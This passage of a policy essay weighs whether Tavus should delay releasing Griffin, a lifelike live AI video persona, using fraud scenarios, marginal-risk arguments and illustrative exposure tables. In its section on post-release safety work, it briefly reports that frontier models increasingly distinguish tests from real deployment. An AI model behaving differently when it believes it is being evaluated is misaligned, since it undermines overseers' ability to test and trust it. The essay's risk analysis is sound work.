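Therefore, the developer should finish the work before it releases the system.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. For example, someone could agree that live personas will fool people and cause harm, but think that waiting is pointless because a rival will release one next month.

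### Will many people be fooled?

The direct evidence for premise 1 is one small study that Tavus ran on its own product, with callers who expected a person.

A better study could find a pass rate far below Tavus' headline figure without making the premise false. The current study's margin of error puts the rate at 35% or more. If people in real life are so much warier that the rate is only a tenth of that, or 3.5%, a million calls would still fool 35,000 people.

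The pace of progress also supports acting before public release. In March 2026, Runway wrote that few people would believe they were talking to a real person, but that this would change very quickly as the technology progressed. Tavus announced Griffin less than seven months later.

### What does a live persona add to free face swaps?

Criminals can already use free or cheap software to show a false face on a live call. A critic of premise 2 can therefore accept that fraud is serious but doubt that Griffin would make it much worse. This objection is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools allow. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) considers the added risk minimal if a model only replicates what is already cheap and accessible, but notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines.

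How much harm live AI personas add depends on the baseline. A hypothetical gang wins over 8 victims a day by text alone and 20 a day once it hires face-swap callers. Live personas could win over 100, but the gang has only enough senior staff and bank accounts to take money from 30. The personas therefore add 10 victims a day compared with face swaps, or 22 compared with text alone.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with the risk without language models, which it estimates from historical rates, past cases and expert advice. Companies often compare a new model with existing AI instead. Under its safety framework, for example, Microsoft considers how much a model adds to "currently available tools and information", including open-weight models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises this approach because it makes Microsoft's assessment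 depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that such comparisons can gradually normalise intolerable risks. Ten releases that each increase the harm by 10% raise it to about 2.6 times its original level, even though no single release looks important.

A comparison made on release day can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. Its better reasoning makes misuse more practical for anyone who gets past its safeguards, and further training can weaken those safeguards. The paper proposes deciding in advance what changes should trigger a new comparison.

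The critic has a fair point about organised fraud, at least while gangs have other bottlenecks, but the objection is much weaker for ordinary companies. A sales firm is unlikely to give its staff false faces, but it might well rent a thousand AI personas and leave out the notice that they are AI. Free face-swap software can't replace those personas, so nearly all of the resulting deception would be new. Premise 2 is therefore stronger for undisclosed commercial calls than for fraud, although the harm to each person is usually smaller.

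### Who pays for the delay?

Waiting also means that people who have done nothing wrong miss out on benefits such as a patient tutor. Runway mentions students who want to practise a conversation a hundred times without judgement, and customers in a different time zone from the support team.

But people can already use less capable personas for both purposes, so during the months of delay they miss only the improvement in quality. Staged release can reduce that loss if it starts with uses that involve no deception. A trainee nurse who knows that the patient on screen is an AI doesn't need protection from mistaking it for a person, so a teaching hospital could have Griffin long before a sales firm does.

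Disclosing that a system is an AI may cost companies more than delaying its release, since customers in the telephone experiment by Luo and colleagues bought far less when the chatbot identified itself. Some of those customers may have turned down something they would have liked. Even so, a company can't fairly weigh sales that depend on customers mistaking an AI for a person against safety.

Waiting could also threaten Tavus's survival, because a less careful competitor could take its customers in the meantime. Tavus has raised about $70 million in total, according to DeepTech深科技. This risk is a weakness in premise 3, and the best remedy is a rule that applies to every provider. Article 50 already does some of this in Europe.

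### Why not just punish misuse?

Many people think the law should punish those who misuse a tool and leave its makers alone. Nobody expects a camera manufacturer to prevent blackmail. Prosecutors can prosecute offenders without slowing down inventors or having to guess what criminals will do.

Punishment is a poor deterrent for fraud on live video, because the culprits are often abroad and the victim may not know who they are. The money may be gone by the time anyone reports the crime. The provider of a hosted persona generates every second of every call on its own machines, so it keeps control of its product in a way that a camera manufacturer doesn't after a sale. That makes it more like a bank, which the law already expects to check its customers and look out for crime. Researchers who publish free software are closer to the camera manufacturer, since they can't supervise what people do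 with it.

Premise 4 adds that timing matters, which is true for some safeguards. Before release, the provider has to change only its own system. If it adds a compulsory notice a year later, it will disrupt thousands of products that customers have built around an unlabelled persona, and those customers will object. Improving consent checks after release also can't undo the deception that earlier copies caused.

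Other safety work can't be done until the system is in real use. Moderators learn how fraudsters behave by seeing actual attempts, and testers seldom think of everything. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that frontier models increasingly distinguish between tests and real deployment, which makes testing before release less reliable. Premise 4 therefore holds for notices, consent checks and the ability to halt a call, but not for detecting abuse. Since only some of the work can be done before release, a series of small releases is better than one long delay.

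### Is it just publicity?

In 2019 critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating GPT-2's dangers to attract attention. Tavus is open to the same suspicion, because saying that a product is too lifelike for general release also advertises it. Neely reports that Griffin's demonstration passed five million views within hours. If competitors soon offer equally lifelike products and nobody uses the extra time, premise 5 fails and Tavus' caution will have mainly benefited the company.

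A company can want publicity and still prevent harm, so whether it has accepted any risk of embarrassment is a more useful test than its motives. Good signs would include publishing the conditions for release, giving outsiders access, and letting them report failures.

How much the waiting achieves then depends on how long Tavus stays ahead. The earlier cases give a rough idea.

| System withheld | Comparable system from others | Gap |
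|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version, February 2019 | Gokaslan and Cohen's copy, August 2019 | 6 months |
| VASA-1, April 2024 | Ditto, early 2025 | About 9 months |

Published work such as *OmniMate* and the talking head from Kravtsov and colleagues already covers much of what Griffin does. The main missing piece is a free model that controls timing, expression and tone together. A free system about as convincing as Griffin-Lite therefore seems likely to appear 6 to 18 months after Griffin's announcement, between April 2027 and April 2028. This forecast is uncertain because it rests on only two precedents, and neither system held a conversation on video.

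A commercial rival could arrive sooner. In September, McDowell wrote that Runway was preparing to release increasingly powerful real-time models in the coming months.

### What others could do with the time

Some protective measures would fit easily into 6 to 18 months and others would not. The times below are estimates.

| Who | Change | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Company finance teams | Require a call-back for large or unusual payments | Weeks |
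| Employers | Meet new remote staff in person, or check their documents through a second channel, before giving them access to systems | One to three months |
| Banks | Stop treating a face on a video call as sufficient proof of identity | A year or more |
| One family | Agree on a phrase for emergencies | An evening |
| Most families | Do the same | Years, if ever |

Banks are slow because they have to replace old systems and satisfy regulators. Altman's remark about voices came 16 months after OpenAI's warning. Families are also slow, since nobody is responsible for getting millions of households to choose a phrase.

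Whether a delay helps depends heavily on when people start adopting protections. Suppose that nobody is protected when Tavus announces Griffin, and that once adoption begins, another 3% of people become protected each month until everyone is. Each month the technology is available adds exposure equal to the fraction of people still unprotected. Suppose also that an equally harmful free system appears after 12 months whatever Tavus does, and that safeguards would cut the harm from Griffin by 40% until then.

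| When people start to protect themselves | When Tavus releases Griffin | Safeguards | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the announcement | Immediately | No | 16.7 |
| At the announcement | After six months | No | 11.2 |
| At the announcement | After six months | Yes | 9.5 |
| Only after release | After six months | No | 16.7 |
| Only after release | After six months | Yes | 14.5 |

With these invented numbers, a six-month delay cuts total exposure by a third, even without safeguards, if people respond to the announcement. If they respond only once the system is in public use, the delay by itself only postpones the same harm by six months, and safeguards reduce exposure by about 13%. Premise 5 therefore depends at least as much on banks, employers and families as on Tavus.

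Tavus could give some of its tester places to banks' fraud teams and police trainers, which would make an early response more likely. These testers could show their staff a live persona in a supervised call and find out which of their procedures it gets past, before criminals have anything as good.
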